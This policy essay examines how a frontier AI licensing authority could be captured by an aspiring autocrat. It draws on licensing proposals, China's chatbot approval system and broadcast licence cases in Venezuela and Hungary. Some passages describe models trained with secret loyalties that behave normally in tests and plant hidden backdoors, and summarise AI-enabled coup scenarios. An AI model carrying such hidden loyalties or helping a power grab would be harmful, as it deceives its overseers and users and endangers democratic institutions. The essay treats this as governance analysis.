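# Could a frontier AI licensing authority be captured by an aspiring autocrat?

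## What would a frontier AI licensing authority do, and what would it mean to capture it?

A frontier AI licensing authority is a public body whose approval a company needs before it may train or release a frontier model, meaning one at or near the most capable in existence. Lawmakers usually identify these models by the amount of computation used to train them. The threshold is 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill, and 10²⁵ in the European Union's AI Act. Supporters of licensing mostly want to prevent accidents and misuse, such as a model helping someone make a pathogen or break into a power grid. But whoever controls a licence also has power over the company that needs it. An elected leader who wants to be rid of courts, critics and serious opponents could try to use that power for political ends, as leaders in several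 countries have done with permits for broadcasters, telecom companies and charities.

### How a licence differs from other rules

Most business activity is lawful unless a rule forbids it. A licensing requirement instead bars anyone from starting until an official gives permission, usually with conditions and for a limited time. An official can therefore block an applicant by not responding. A drug maker, for example, cannot sell a drug while its application sits unread, and nobody has to give a reason. Firms sometimes wait for approval that no law requires, which is de facto licensing. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI did this with its GPT-5.6 model in 2026.

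Registration is much lighter than licensing. A company gives the state its name and some basic details, then continues its work. Under a disclosure duty, it must also publish or report information such as safety plans, test results and accidents. It may be fined for leaving them out, but its release date does not depend on anyone's opinion of what it reported. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Liability applies only after someone has been harmed, and that person must sue and prove the case.

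People do not always distinguish licensing from registration. In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024) describes a licensing system as one in which developers register with a government body, which then requires certain practices of them. The label matters less than whether an official can stop the activity by refusing approval or failing to respond.

Smith, a policy analyst at the RAND Corporation, justifies giving an authority that power by pointing to harms so severe that a remedy afterwards would be little use. Anderljung and Korinek (2024) argue in *Frontier AI Regulation* that companies should have to show a regulator that their riskiest systems are safe enough, as makers of medicines and aircraft already must, because the industry knows far more about its models than any regulator does. They also note that, under the law as of January 2024, it was unclear what the US government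 could have done if the Department of Commerce had learned that a dangerous model was about to be released without safeguards.

These are good arguments, but putting the burden of proof on the company has a drawback that neither essay discusses at length. An official who wants to hurt the company can do so by remaining unconvinced, without having to prove anything.

### Where a licence could apply

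Producing a frontier model involves setting up a very large cluster of specialised chips, training the model on it, and releasing the model. Smith proposes that a government could require a licence at any of these stages. In Smith's example, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centres, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer the finished model to customers. The think tank LawAI distinguishes the same three stages in *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, and adds that US companies already need an export licence to send advanced chips to China.

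The campaign group ControlAI, for example, proposes a compute licence for clusters in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. Cloud providers and data centres that can perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second would need the licence, and would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are. This is a low threshold, since a data centre running nonstop at exactly that speed would take a little over three years to reach 10²⁵ operations, ControlAI's threshold for a training licence. The compute licence would therefore cover many firms that never come close to training a frontier model, and affect everyone who rents from them.

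A training licence is granted before there is a model to test, so it has to be based on the developer's plans and precautions. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023), a white paper by experts from universities, think tanks and industry, suggests requiring protection against theft, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each new training run. It argues for regulating this early because thieves can steal a model before release and companies use models internally long before the public sees them. Requiring permission at the development stage is unusual but has precedents. Anyone who wants to test-fly an experimental aircraft in the United States needs a special certificate, and laboratories that keep certain dangerous pathogens must register and admit inspectors.

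The release licence looks most like ordinary product approval. The developer shows that the model meets a set of safety standards, and keeps the licence as long as the model still meets them. Smith would add duties after release, including monitoring the model's inputs and outputs for signs of danger. ControlAI proposes a further licence for companies that build applications on an approved model, with automatic approval if the application adds no significant new capability.

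At each of these points the authority can grant a licence or refuse it. A company can challenge a refusal in court, but a delay often gives it no document to challenge, and can do almost as much harm in a field where competitors catch up within months. The authority can also attach conditions to a licence, anything from a security audit to a limit on who may use the model. It can inspect a company, which may mean seeing its most valuable secrets, and it can revoke a licence. ControlAI's regulator could withdraw licences, delete a developer's systems and pursue the developer criminally if it broke certain prohibitions, and a separate safety board could order a shutdown. These powers affect how a company behaves even if nobody ever uses them.

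Officials would probably have a great deal of discretion, because the standards are young. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues listed objectivity, meaning "relying as little as possible on an evaluator's judgment or discretion", among the qualities that tests for dangerous capabilities still needed. Testing has improved since then, but someone still has to decide what risk is acceptable, and Anderljung and Korinek give that decision to the regulator. They add that training computation is only a proxy for capability, and capability only a proxy for risk, so someone will have to keep redrawing the line between models that need a licence and models that do not. Smith goes further and asks for a body that can respond to surprises in a "bold and flexible manner". This discretion is sensible for safety, but a captured authority would have it too.

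### The proposals of 2023 to 2026

The idea of licensing frontier AI reached a wide audience on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a US Senate subcommittee. Asked what he would do first, Altman proposed a new agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away, according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*.

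The white paper that Anderljung and colleagues published two months later is more cautious than its reputation suggests. They held that licensing made sense only for the highest-risk activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate, and they thought that imposing it on the models of 2023 might be excessive. They wanted governments to develop standards and see more of the companies' work before requiring licenses.

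The senators who had run the hearing, Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, then issued a framework for legislation. The text, from the Office of Senator Blumenthal, calls for an independent oversight body to license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4. Developers would have to manage risks, test models before deployment, control their data and report incidents. The body could audit applicants, and state attorneys general might share enforcement power. The framework does not define "independent" or specify who would appoint the body's leaders or who could dismiss them.

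In September 2025 the same two senators introduced the evaluation bill, which dropped the independent body. It places the programme inside the Department of Energy, under a cabinet secretary whom the president can dismiss at will. Developers of models above the 10²⁶ threshold would have to take part in government testing and hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on request. Nobody could deploy such a model without complying, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* calls this pre-market approval and predicts that civil-liberties advocates will object to its home in an energy department.

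"Approval" is a little too strong, because a developer complies by taking part and supplying what the secretary requests. The bill does not require the model to pass, and it gives the secretary no express power to refuse. But it also sets no deadline for finishing a test and no firm limit on requests for material, so a secretary who wanted to delay one company's model could keep asking for more. The bill limits the secretary more strictly in other ways. The secretary would need a joint resolution of Congress to change the computation threshold, which would make it hard to adjust the threshold for a particular firm, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Within 360 days, the secretary would also have to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress, including licensing requirements.

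A year later, Hawley and Blumenthal were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote on an AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). By December 2026 there were three newer proposals, the SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER bills. Each would let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). MONITOR would create a full licensing system, requiring approval before any advanced model is released.

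### Capture by industry and capture by the executive

Economists writing about regulatory capture nearly always mean capture by industry, in which the regulated firms come to control the regulator and use it for commercial ends. George Stigler gave the classic account in 1971, arguing that industries often seek regulation because it can keep competitors out. The AI proposals include measures to prevent this kind of capture. The 2023 framework has conflict-of-interest rules "to mitigate capture and revolving door concerns". Anderljung and colleagues worry that a regulator short of expertise will depend on the companies to understand the technology. They suggest waiting periods before officials take industry jobs, staff rotation, and advice from independent experts.

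Executive capture is control of the regulator by the head of government for political ends. An authority captured by industry tends to be lenient with established companies and strict with newcomers, whereas executive capture shows up as different treatment of companies with similar models, depending on their politics: whom the owner funds, what the firm has said in public, and perhaps what its model outputs about the government. Both can occur together if a company offers loyalty in return for protection from competitors.

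The usual remedies against industry capture do little to prevent capture by a president. A waiting period before an official can join an AI company does not stop a president from pressuring the authority's director. Rotating staff might even help the president, since it provides an excuse to reassign an uncooperative examiner.

Executive capture can be hard to tell from ordinary democratic control. Voters elect a president partly to set policy, so a president who orders stricter testing of every frontier model is doing the job, even if the companies object. Refusing a licence because the applicant's owner supports the opposition is capture. The hard case is one in which a company has a real safety problem, the president dislikes its owner, and the official cites only the safety problem. If the dislike decided the matter, the safety problem was a pretext, even though it was a lawful reason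 for the decision. Outsiders may be unable to tell such a decision from an honest one, so a government that acts in good faith against a company run by its critics will always be suspected of using a pretext.

### Why an aspiring autocrat would use the law

The leaders in question govern, or are trying to build, what political scientists call hybrid regimes, which hold real elections but abuse state power to tilt them. The most influential definition comes from Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way's 2002 essay "Elections Without Democracy", which uses the term competitive authoritarianism. The essay starts from four criteria for a democracy: elections are free and fair; virtually all adults can vote; civil liberties are broadly protected, including a free press and the freedom to criticise the government without reprisal; and elected officials actually govern, without being controlled by the army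 or clergy. In a competitive authoritarian regime, these institutions exist and people treat them as the main way to gain power, but incumbents break the rules "so often and to such an extent" (as quoted by the *Journal of Democracy*) that the country falls below the minimum for democracy. The opposition can still win, but it competes at a disadvantage.

Such regimes are common. Levitsky and Way's 2010 book, *Competitive Authoritarianism*, counted 33 in 1995. Levitsky and Way (2020) named Hungary, the Philippines, Turkey and Venezuela among the countries that had decayed from democracy into competitive authoritarianism, though Venezuela had since become fully authoritarian.

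In the 2002 essay, Levitsky and Way also wrote that incumbents of this kind prefer to harass critics within the letter of the law, using tax inspectors, friendly judges and other state agencies. They seldom ban the opposition or close every newspaper. Nancy Bermeo's "On Democratic Backsliding" (2016) found the same tendency on a larger scale. Since the Cold War, classic coups and crude election-day fraud had become rarer, while "executive aggrandizement" had become more important. Bermeo used this term for when an elected leader weakens the checks on executive power one at a time, through legal channels such as a parliamentary vote, a referendum or a court ruling, and leaves the opposition less and less able to resist.

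In "Autocratic Legalism" (2018), the law and politics scholar Kim Lane Scheppele examined leaders, prominently Viktor Orbán of Hungary, who used election victories as a mandate to rewrite laws and constitutions to concentrate power in their own hands. Much of what they enacted looked unremarkable. In an earlier article, Scheppele had called the result a "Frankenstate", whose parts may each come from a respectable democracy but cause harm in combination. Foreign critics who object to one law will be told that another country has the same one.

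These accounts explain why such a leader would rather withhold a permit than send the police. The leader still has to face elections and usually wants to keep foreign investors and allies, so the appearance of legality is valuable. Unlike a raid on an opponent's office, an agency's finding that a company's paperwork is incomplete does not make news around the world, and the company's lawyers must then dispute the paperwork. None of the three works concerns AI, and their evidence comes largely from countries where the leader made substantial progress toward autocracy, so they are a better guide to the methods of an aspiring autocrat than to how often one will appear or succeed.

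A frontier AI licence would suit those methods. Each decision concerns one company, the reasons are technical, and few people outside the industry can check them. Some of the evidence may also be secret. The 2025 Senate bill provides for classified testing, understandably, since the results could reveal how well a model can make weapons. But an opposition politician who suspected that a licensing decision was a pretext might be unable to read the test results.

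## What could a ruler gain by controlling AI licences?

The simplest way a ruler could use licences is to punish critics. A developer spends heavily to train a model and earns the money back after release, mostly in the months before competitors offer something as good. If the authority holds up a release by a critic's company, the company goes on paying for staff and data centres while its customers look elsewhere. Other developers will notice, so punishing one company can make all of them more careful about criticising the ruler.

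### Favours and early access

Delaying one company's licence helps its rivals, so a ruler could also use delays to reward an ally. The authority could do this without lowering its safety standard, by reviewing the ally's model first. Suppose two companies finish similar models in the same week, and the authority clears one in ten days and the other in ten weeks. The first company has about two months to sign up businesses, many of which will build their software around its model and be reluctant to switch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Adam Conner, Center for American Progress, 2026) raises the possibility that a president might block one company's model while approving a competitor's, perhaps a company in which the president's family has invested. An ally could also return the favour with campaign money, or with kinder coverage if its owner has a newspaper.

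A ruler could also influence which customers get a new model first. There are good reasons to release a powerful model in stages. If it is very good at finding flaws in software, for example, the people who maintain that software need time to fix them before criminals get the model. Conner gives the example of an American election in which the government secretly accepts the Republican National Committee as a "trusted partner" and leaves out the Democratic National Committee. For some weeks before the vote, one party could use the new model to write and test advertising, search its opponents' records and analyse voter data, while the other had only the older one. Conner offers this as a hypothetical, and the advantage would depend on how much better the new model was.

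The same choice arises for newspapers and for law firms that sue the government. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, proposes that anyone facing hostile action from the government should have AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses against them. A captured authority could do the opposite by giving prosecutors a model months before defence lawyers could buy it.

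### Control over what models say and whom they serve

A licence condition could cover a model's answers. Some such conditions would be reasonable, such as a ban on giving voters the wrong polling date. But a ruler could stretch a rule on "election integrity" to require models to call a corruption case unproven, or to leave an opposition party's best-known promise out of a summary of its programme. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has warned that vague legal terms would invite this.

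Users would find a slant in a chatbot harder to notice than a story dropped by a television channel, which they can compare with other channels. A chatbot answers each user in private, and its wording changes from one conversation to the next. Researchers could find a slant by putting the same questions to the model thousands of times, but they would still have to show that the government had asked for it, because a company can produce a slanted model by accident or by its own choice. Conner thinks it "easy to imagine" the Trump administration secretly demanding unconstitutional content rules as a condition of release, and points to its executive order against "woke AI", but cites no case of such a demand.

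A ruler may care more about what a model can be used for than about its opinions. Developers forbid some uses of their models, and the authority could approve the public version on the understanding that the police and the army would get another version without those limits. (The Pentagon and Anthropic have been in dispute since February 2026 over a contract for military use.) A government can want an unrestricted version for ordinary reasons, because an army doesn't like a supplier deciding which lawful operations it may carry out. That version becomes dangerous when an operation is unlawful and the supplier's refusal would have been one of the few obstacles to it.

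An even more extreme demand would be for a model with a secret loyalty. The developer, or a few of its employees, would train the model to serve the ruler's interests while behaving normally in tests. Such a model might leave a hidden way into software it wrote for an opposition newspaper. A licensing authority would be well placed to ask for this, because it would also run the tests and could certify the model as clean. This is probably the least likely demand described here, since any engineer who knew about it could expose it.

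Inspection gives the ruler information even if the authority never refuses anyone a licence. An inspector may see a company's code, training methods and release plans, all of which would be valuable to a competitor friendly to the ruler. An inspector may also find an old breach of the rules, which the ruler can hold back until the company causes trouble. If the licence requires the developer to monitor how people use the model, as some proposals do, the developer will have records of what users asked, including what journalists and opposition politicians asked about their work. Confidentiality rules help stop an inspector from selling secrets to a rival, but they help much less when the inspector's superior wants the secrets.

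### Why a company may give in before anyone orders it to

A ruler can get most of these benefits without refusing a licence, because companies often do what they think the government wants before it orders them to. This is called anticipatory compliance, and it happens largely because companies expect to lose less by complying than by putting their licence at risk.

Suppose an official lets a developer know that the government would be grateful for something, such as a change in how the model describes the president. Let *c* be what the change would cost the company. Let *L* be the company's loss if the authority puts its next release on hold. Even a company in good standing has some chance of a hold, *p₀*, because safety tests sometimes turn up real problems. If the company turns the official down, it believes the chance will rise to *p₁*. Doing the favour costs *c* + *p₀L* on average, and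 declining costs *p₁L*. So a company that cares only about money gives in when

*c* < (*p₁* − *p₀*) × *L*.

As an illustration, if the new model would earn $400 million a week and a hold would last six weeks, *L* is $2.4 billion. If doing the favour cuts the chance of a hold from 35% to 5%, it reduces the company's expected loss by 30% of $2.4 billion, or $720 million. The company should therefore agree to any favour that costs it less than $720 million. Editing some of the model's answers, dropping a lawsuit or replacing an executive whom the president dislikes would usually cost far less.

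The company in this example expects to get its licence on time even if it says no, because the chance of a hold is only 35%. The threat works even though the authority probably wouldn't carry it out. If the company gives in, the authority's files will show an ordinary application and a prompt approval 95 times in 100, and a hold for a real safety problem the other five times. Nobody will have refused a licence or issued an order, and the files won't mention the favour. A court or journalist who checked every refusal for political bias would find no evidence of it, and might conclude that the authority was fair.

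The result depends heavily on the length of the hold and the company's sales. If the longest possible hold were two weeks, the limit would fall from $720 million to $240 million. A company with sales of $20 million a week would give up at most $36 million to avoid the six-week hold. But a late release can lose customers for good, and a few weeks' sales would then understate the damage. The model also leaves out some reasons to resist. Employees may resign if they learn what the company has agreed to, and foreign customers may stop trusting its products. Those losses belong in *c* and could be very large. A company that expects more demands may also refuse the first one, even at a loss, to show that it is not an easy target.

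The company has to guess these probabilities, and it will base its guesses largely on what has happened to others. One visible punishment can therefore change estimates across a whole industry. This can happen even if the government had no political motive, because a company that wrongly believes a licence was held up for political reasons will behave just as it would if it were right.

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 may show how government action against one company can influence another. Two weeks earlier, the US Department of Commerce had applied export controls that forced two of Anthropic's models off the market. OpenAI announced that it would start with a limited preview for a small group of partners, and said the government had asked for this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news". Conner infers that OpenAI had taken note of what happened to Anthropic, and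 calls the export controls an implicit threat to every later frontier model. The timing is consistent with that inference, but OpenAI might have agreed to the government's request anyway. The government may also have had a real security concern, and Conner grants that its action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

### China's approval system for public AI services

China already runs an approval system with political conditions. It covers generative AI that companies offer to the public, so even a small firm's chatbot can need approval. Research and internal use are exempt as long as the public has no access. The legal basis is the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect on 15 August 2023 and remain in force. Article 4 requires providers to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", twelve values,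 including patriotism and harmony, that the Communist Party adopted in 2012. It also bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability, alongside terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity and false information.

Article 17 requires services able to shape public opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the state. Scholars have disagreed about whether this is merely registration. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes the dispute in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* (2024). Angela Huyue Zhang cited lawyers who said that many companies only had to register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan thought that officials had turned registration into something closer to licensing by withholding their acceptance until they were satisfied with a model. Bit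 Wise interviewed several Chinese lawyers who had taken companies through the process, and their accounts mostly support Sheehan.

According to those lawyers, a company usually starts by filing its algorithm with the national internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, a step that is largely a formality. A public chatbot then needs a second, much harder filing. The company hands over its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords, its test questions and a report on its own safety tests. It also creates accounts so that provincial officials or their contractors can test the model before launch. If the officials don't like the answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again, which can take several rounds.

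One lawyer pointed out that a company can't really fail, because it is just treated as not having passed yet. The regulator publicly lists the services that have completed the filing but not those that haven't, so a company can be stuck for months without any refusal on record. The interviews date from April to June 2024, when the procedure was changing often and the lawyers sometimes contradicted one another, so details may have changed since. *Cybersecurity 2026*, by the lawyers Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), confirms that the double filing is still in place.

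A national standard turns the political conditions into scored tests. The current version, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. It lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group is content that violates the core socialist values, and its eight entries largely repeat the bans in Article 4. The other groups cover discrimination, commercial violations such as infringing copyright, harm to other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. A company prepares three sets of questions and tests its model on a random sample from each.

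| Type of question | Minimum number prepared | Minimum sample | Score needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers free of the listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The rules give extra weight to politics. The general set needs at least 50 questions for each risk in the first two groups, but only 20 for each of the others. The company must also keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords, including at least 200 for each of the eight risks under core socialist values. It must update the keywords every week and the questions every month. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, Bit Wise's explainer of the 2024 draft, connects the monthly updates with changing censorship orders.

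The set of questions that a model should answer has to include some about China's political system, beliefs, history and heroic martyrs. The model may refuse no more than 15 questions in a sample of 300, so a developer can't play safe by making it refuse everything to do with politics. This protects users from a chatbot that refuses too much to be useful, but it also means that the model has to discuss the political system in terms that pass the general test. The state can therefore shape what models say about these subjects, as well as stop them from discussing others.

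The standard is formally a recommendation, and companies run its tests themselves. Officials then do their own testing during the filing. NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells compliance services, has said that provincial regulators often want better results than the standard requires. Bit Wise reports that NetEase advised clients to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 general questions and to show a refusal rate of at least 97%. Meeting the written pass mark may therefore not be enough for approval, which gives companies that want to be sure of it a reason to censor more than the standard requires.

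A large industry has developed despite these conditions. By August 2024, 190 models had completed the filing. By 31 October 2026 the total was 1,245 services, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a regular notice of newly approved services. Local offices had registered another 955 applications built on approved models. The totals don't show how many companies gave up or how much the others changed their models to gain approval, but they suggest that a government can impose political tests on chatbots without stopping companies from launching them.

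China is a one-party state, though, and its regulator openly does what the law requires, so nobody had to capture it. An aspiring autocrat in a country with working courts and a free press could hardly publish a list of forbidden political answers, and would have to make such demands privately or describe them as safety measures. That would make the demands harder to enforce with thousands of test questions, since many people would see the questions.

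The Chinese system also has little to do with the dangers that led people to propose frontier licensing. An earlier technical document included an instruction for developers to watch for models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons. The draft standard omitted this instruction. The final list of 31 risks doesn't explicitly include these dangers, so a model could meet the standard without anyone testing for them.

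### Why AI developers could matter more than broadcasters

A ruler who controls television can already reward friends, punish critics and influence what voters hear. "AI-Enabled Coups" (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives a reason to think control of AI could be worth much more. Anyone who seizes power illegally has always needed many others to help, or at least to stand aside. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep offices running. They can refuse, and the fear that they will helps protect a democracy. If AI systems could do enough of this work, a leader would need far fewer willing people.

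Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways AI could help someone seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly obey the leader, even when the orders are illegal. Somebody could build secret loyalties into systems that others then install in armies and ministries. Or a small group could have sole access to the most capable AI, and use it to plan strategy, design weapons, persuade the public and break into computer systems. The essay covers seizures of power by company executives and military officers as well as heads of state, and its argument does not depend on a licensing authority. But such an authority would deal with every leading developer, and a ruler who controlled it could ask for obedient systems, secret loyalties or exclusive access in return for a licence.

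Training a frontier model costs so much that only a few companies can do it, so the tax office, the army, a newspaper and the opposition's headquarters may all use the same company's models. If a ruler won a concession from that company, it could affect all of them. Taking over a television station, by contrast, changes only what people see on that station, and the ruler still has to rely on human police officers to arrest anyone.

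Amodei similarly fears that a fully automated army of drones would be less likely than professional soldiers to object to an unlawful order, and that an AI system could work out every citizen's private thoughts from data already on sale. He nevertheless wants the government to be able to block dangerous models. The power would cover only cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse, and it would need safeguards against "political favoritism". Amodei has an obvious interest, because he runs a company that would need approval and is in a dispute with the present government. But he also argues that companies can't be fully trusted with AI, which is a less convenient position for the head of one.

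The coup argument is partly speculative, though some of the abilities it relies on already exist. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed in 2026 that a frontier model could be a serious threat to computer security. Replacing soldiers and police is much further off, because it would take huge numbers of reliable machines as well as clever software, and the armed forces would have to buy and install them while other people watched. Exclusive access gives a ruler a lasting advantage only if the leading model stays well ahead. If competitors catch up within months, the ruler has to act before they do. A secret loyalty built into a model would have to go undetected in tests by customers, rival companies and foreign governments. Nobody has yet carried out a coup of the kind that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe, so there are no past cases from which to estimate the odds.

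An elected leader who weakens democracy step by step needs much less from AI than the organiser of a sudden coup. Such a leader would benefit now from better surveillance of opponents and from chatbots that are slightly more favourable to the leader, and neither requires a model that can replace an army.

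## How have hybrid regimes used broadcast licences against critical media?

Governments in Hungary, the Philippines, Turkey and Venezuela have used licensing rules against broadcasters that criticised them. Levitsky and Way counted all four countries as hybrid regimes. Radio and television stations need licences almost everywhere, because two stations can't use the same frequency in the same place. A government that controls renewals therefore has much the same power over a broadcaster as an AI licensing authority would have over a developer.

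### RCTV in Venezuela

Radio Caracas Televisión (RCTV) went on air in 1953 and was Venezuela's most watched channel in 2006, mainly for its soap operas, game shows and comedy. Its news programmes were hostile to President Hugo Chávez. The regulator, CONATEL, was autonomous on paper, but the president appointed and removed its directors, as the Inter-American Court of Human Rights noted in *Granier v. Venezuela*, the later case over RCTV's closure. In 2007 CONATEL's head was also the telecommunications minister.

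Chávez had a serious grievance against RCTV and other private channels. In April 2002 a group of officers and civilians removed him from power for two days. The channels covered the opposition's marches at length and largely ignored the protests demanding his return. Over the next few years Chávez repeatedly threatened their licences. In one broadcast he compared a television concession to permission to use a state water pipe, and said the state would withdraw that permission at once from anyone who poisoned the water.

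Chávez eventually used the expiry of RCTV's concession as his legal reason. A 1987 decree had given existing stations 20 years, so the concession ran out on 27 May 2007. On 28 December 2006, Chávez told the armed forces that the channel would not get another one. The minister issued the formal decision three months later. It described the expiry as the passage of time, not a penalty, and reserved the frequency for a new public channel that would open the airwaves to more voices.

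RCTV thought it had a right to stay on air because the 1987 decree gave stations that had obeyed the law a preference for another 20 years. The minister held that nobody could use this preference against the state, which owned the airwaves. In 2002, RCTV had also applied to convert its concession under a newer law. CONATEL missed the two-year deadline for deciding such applications and replied only in March 2007, when it closed the file.

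The Center for Economic and Policy Research, a think tank in Washington, defended the government in *Venezuela and the Media*. It said that every country grants licences for a limited time, that private owners critical of Chávez still dominated the Venezuelan media, and that RCTV could continue on cable. Human Rights Watch said in 2008 that public debate was still vibrant, but accused the government of discriminating against opposition media.

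The treatment of other stations supports that accusation. The concessions of four other television stations expired on the same day as RCTV's, and CONATEL renewed all four. One was Venevisión, which had 27% of the audience in 2006 against RCTV's 28%. Its owners had reportedly also met the leader of the 2002 coup while he was in power. Unlike RCTV, Venevisión had become far less critical of the government in 2004, according to *Collateral Censorship*, by the political scientists Kronick and Marshall (2024).

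RCTV went off the air at midnight on 27 May, and the state channel TVes replaced it on the same frequency. TVes also got RCTV's transmitters and antennas, because Venezuela's Supreme Court had ordered their "temporary" transfer two days earlier. RCTV soon reappeared on cable, which most households didn't have. The government then reclassified it as a domestic channel, which required it to carry the president's speeches. When RCTV refused in January 2010, the cable companies dropped it.

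RCTV's staff asked Venezuela's Supreme Court for protection in February 2007. The court waited until 17 May and then rejected the case, partly on the ground that the minister had by then answered RCTV, so the lack of an answer was no longer causing harm. One judge, Pedro Rondón Haaz, objected that the staff had complained about the decision-maker's bias, not the delay.

The Inter-American Court ruled in June 2015, eight years after the closure. It initially presumed that officials had acted in good faith, and it accepted that more variety in the media was a legitimate aim. But after reviewing what Chávez and his ministers had said since 2002, it concluded that the real reason for the closure was to "silence critics of the government" (quoted in Media Defence, *Inter-American court orders RCTV reinstatement*). The court told Venezuela to restore the concession and return the equipment (Stabroek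 News, *Rights court tells Venezuela to restore opposition TV*, 2015). Venezuela's Supreme Court declared the ruling unenforceable within days, and the government of Nicolás Maduro, Chávez's successor, never gave the frequency back. The judges had excluded RCTV's removal from cable from the case.

### Klubrádió in Hungary

Klubrádió, a Budapest talk station, gave airtime to opposition politicians and independent experts. Its seven-year contract was due to end in February 2021, and it could request a five-year renewal without competing for the frequency. The Media Council, whose members were all nominated by Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, refused the renewal in September 2020.

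Klubrádió was refused renewal because it had failed to submit monthly reports on its programming quotas in 2016, according to Sorbán (2026), in *Rejection of Klubrádió’s frequency license renewal application ruled unlawful*. It had already paid fines for this, Courthouse News reported. But two such failures within a year counted as a "repeated" infringement, which automatically ruled out renewal under Hungarian law.

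NMHH (2020), the media authority to which the council belongs, defended the refusal by arguing that the law left the council no discretion and that the rule dated from 1996, long before Orbán's return to power in 2010. It added that the council had refused renewal to 11 other stations on legal grounds since 2016, and that it had given Klubrádió several small grants, which it would be unlikely to do if it wanted to silence the station.

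These are fair points about the first refusal, but they apply less well to what came next. A station that lost its renewal could still bid for its old frequency, and four of the 11 on the authority's list had already got theirs back that way. Klubrádió also bid, and its bid was the only one left when the council declared it invalid in March 2021. The council objected to an inconsistency in the programme schedule, which was a five-minute difference between two forms according to Verfassungsblog's *The Frequencies of Freedom* (2026). It also objected that a planned repeat of a morning show didn't meet the definition of a repeat, because Klubrádió would edit the show first. Finally, it objected to the station's debts, which exceeded its assets. That could be a real worry about a broadcaster, but the call for bids had set no condition about it.

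Klubrádió had long been in conflict with the council. Melinda Rucz's Verfassungsblog analysis describes earlier refusals and delays, including a dispute over the station's failure to sign the blank back pages of a contract.

Klubrádió left the airwaves in February 2021 and has broadcast online since. The council gave the frequency temporarily to Spirit FM, part of the ATV media group. Beswick (*Klubrádió*, 2021) described the group as close to Orbán, while the regulator denied any political motive. In 2022 Klubrádió competed with Spirit FM for a ten-year licence and lost. The council said Spirit FM repeated its programmes less often, according to Hungarian Politics (2022), which added that an online station has trouble reaching older listeners and people in cars.

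Hungary's courts sided with the council. The Curia, the country's highest ordinary court, held in September 2021 that any one of the faults in the bid was enough to invalidate it, and that judges could not make an exception to protect media diversity (*Final judgment in the Klubrádió frequency tender case*). The Constitutional Court rejected the station's complaint in February 2022.

The European Commission had opened its own proceedings in June 2021, but the EU's Court of Justice did not give judgment until 26 February 2026, five years after Klubrádió went off air. According to the court's press release, *Failure of a Member State to fulfil its obligations* (2026), the judges found it disproportionate to refuse renewal automatically over minor, formal breaches that the authorities had already punished, and to reject the station's bid over small errors. They also found that Hungary had decided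 too late, had judged the bid by unpublished financial conditions, and had violated freedom of expression.

The press release mentions no finding that the council acted out of political hostility. The judges didn't need one, because they could compare how serious the fault was with how severe the consequence was. This test is useful because most governments would be more discreet than Chávez, who gave the Inter-American Court plenty of evidence of his motive by announcing his reasons on television for years.

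The judgment did not give Klubrádió its frequency back. Orbán lost the election in April 2026, and in June the new culture minister told Klubrádió that the old government had never carried out the judgment. In October Gábor Polyák, the new chair of the Media Council, apologised to the station but said it would have to compete in a new tender (Molnár 2026, *Polyák Gábor bocsánatot kért a Klubrádiótól*). András Arató, who runs Klubrádió, replied that the station could lose a fair tender, which would leave Hungary without having complied with the judgment. Polyák expects the first call for tenders in early 2027 and the winner to be on air around the middle of that year (Ancsy 2026, *Három fővárosi rádiós frekvenciát pályáztathat a közeljövőben a médiatanács*). Even if Klubrádió wins, it will have been off the air for more than six years.

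### ABS-CBN in the Philippines

In the Philippines a broadcaster needs a franchise from Congress as well as a permit from the regulator, the National Telecommunications Commission. President Rodrigo Duterte could veto a bill renewing the franchise of ABS-CBN, the country's largest network, but only Congress could pass one. His allies had a large majority in the House of Representatives, where franchise bills start.

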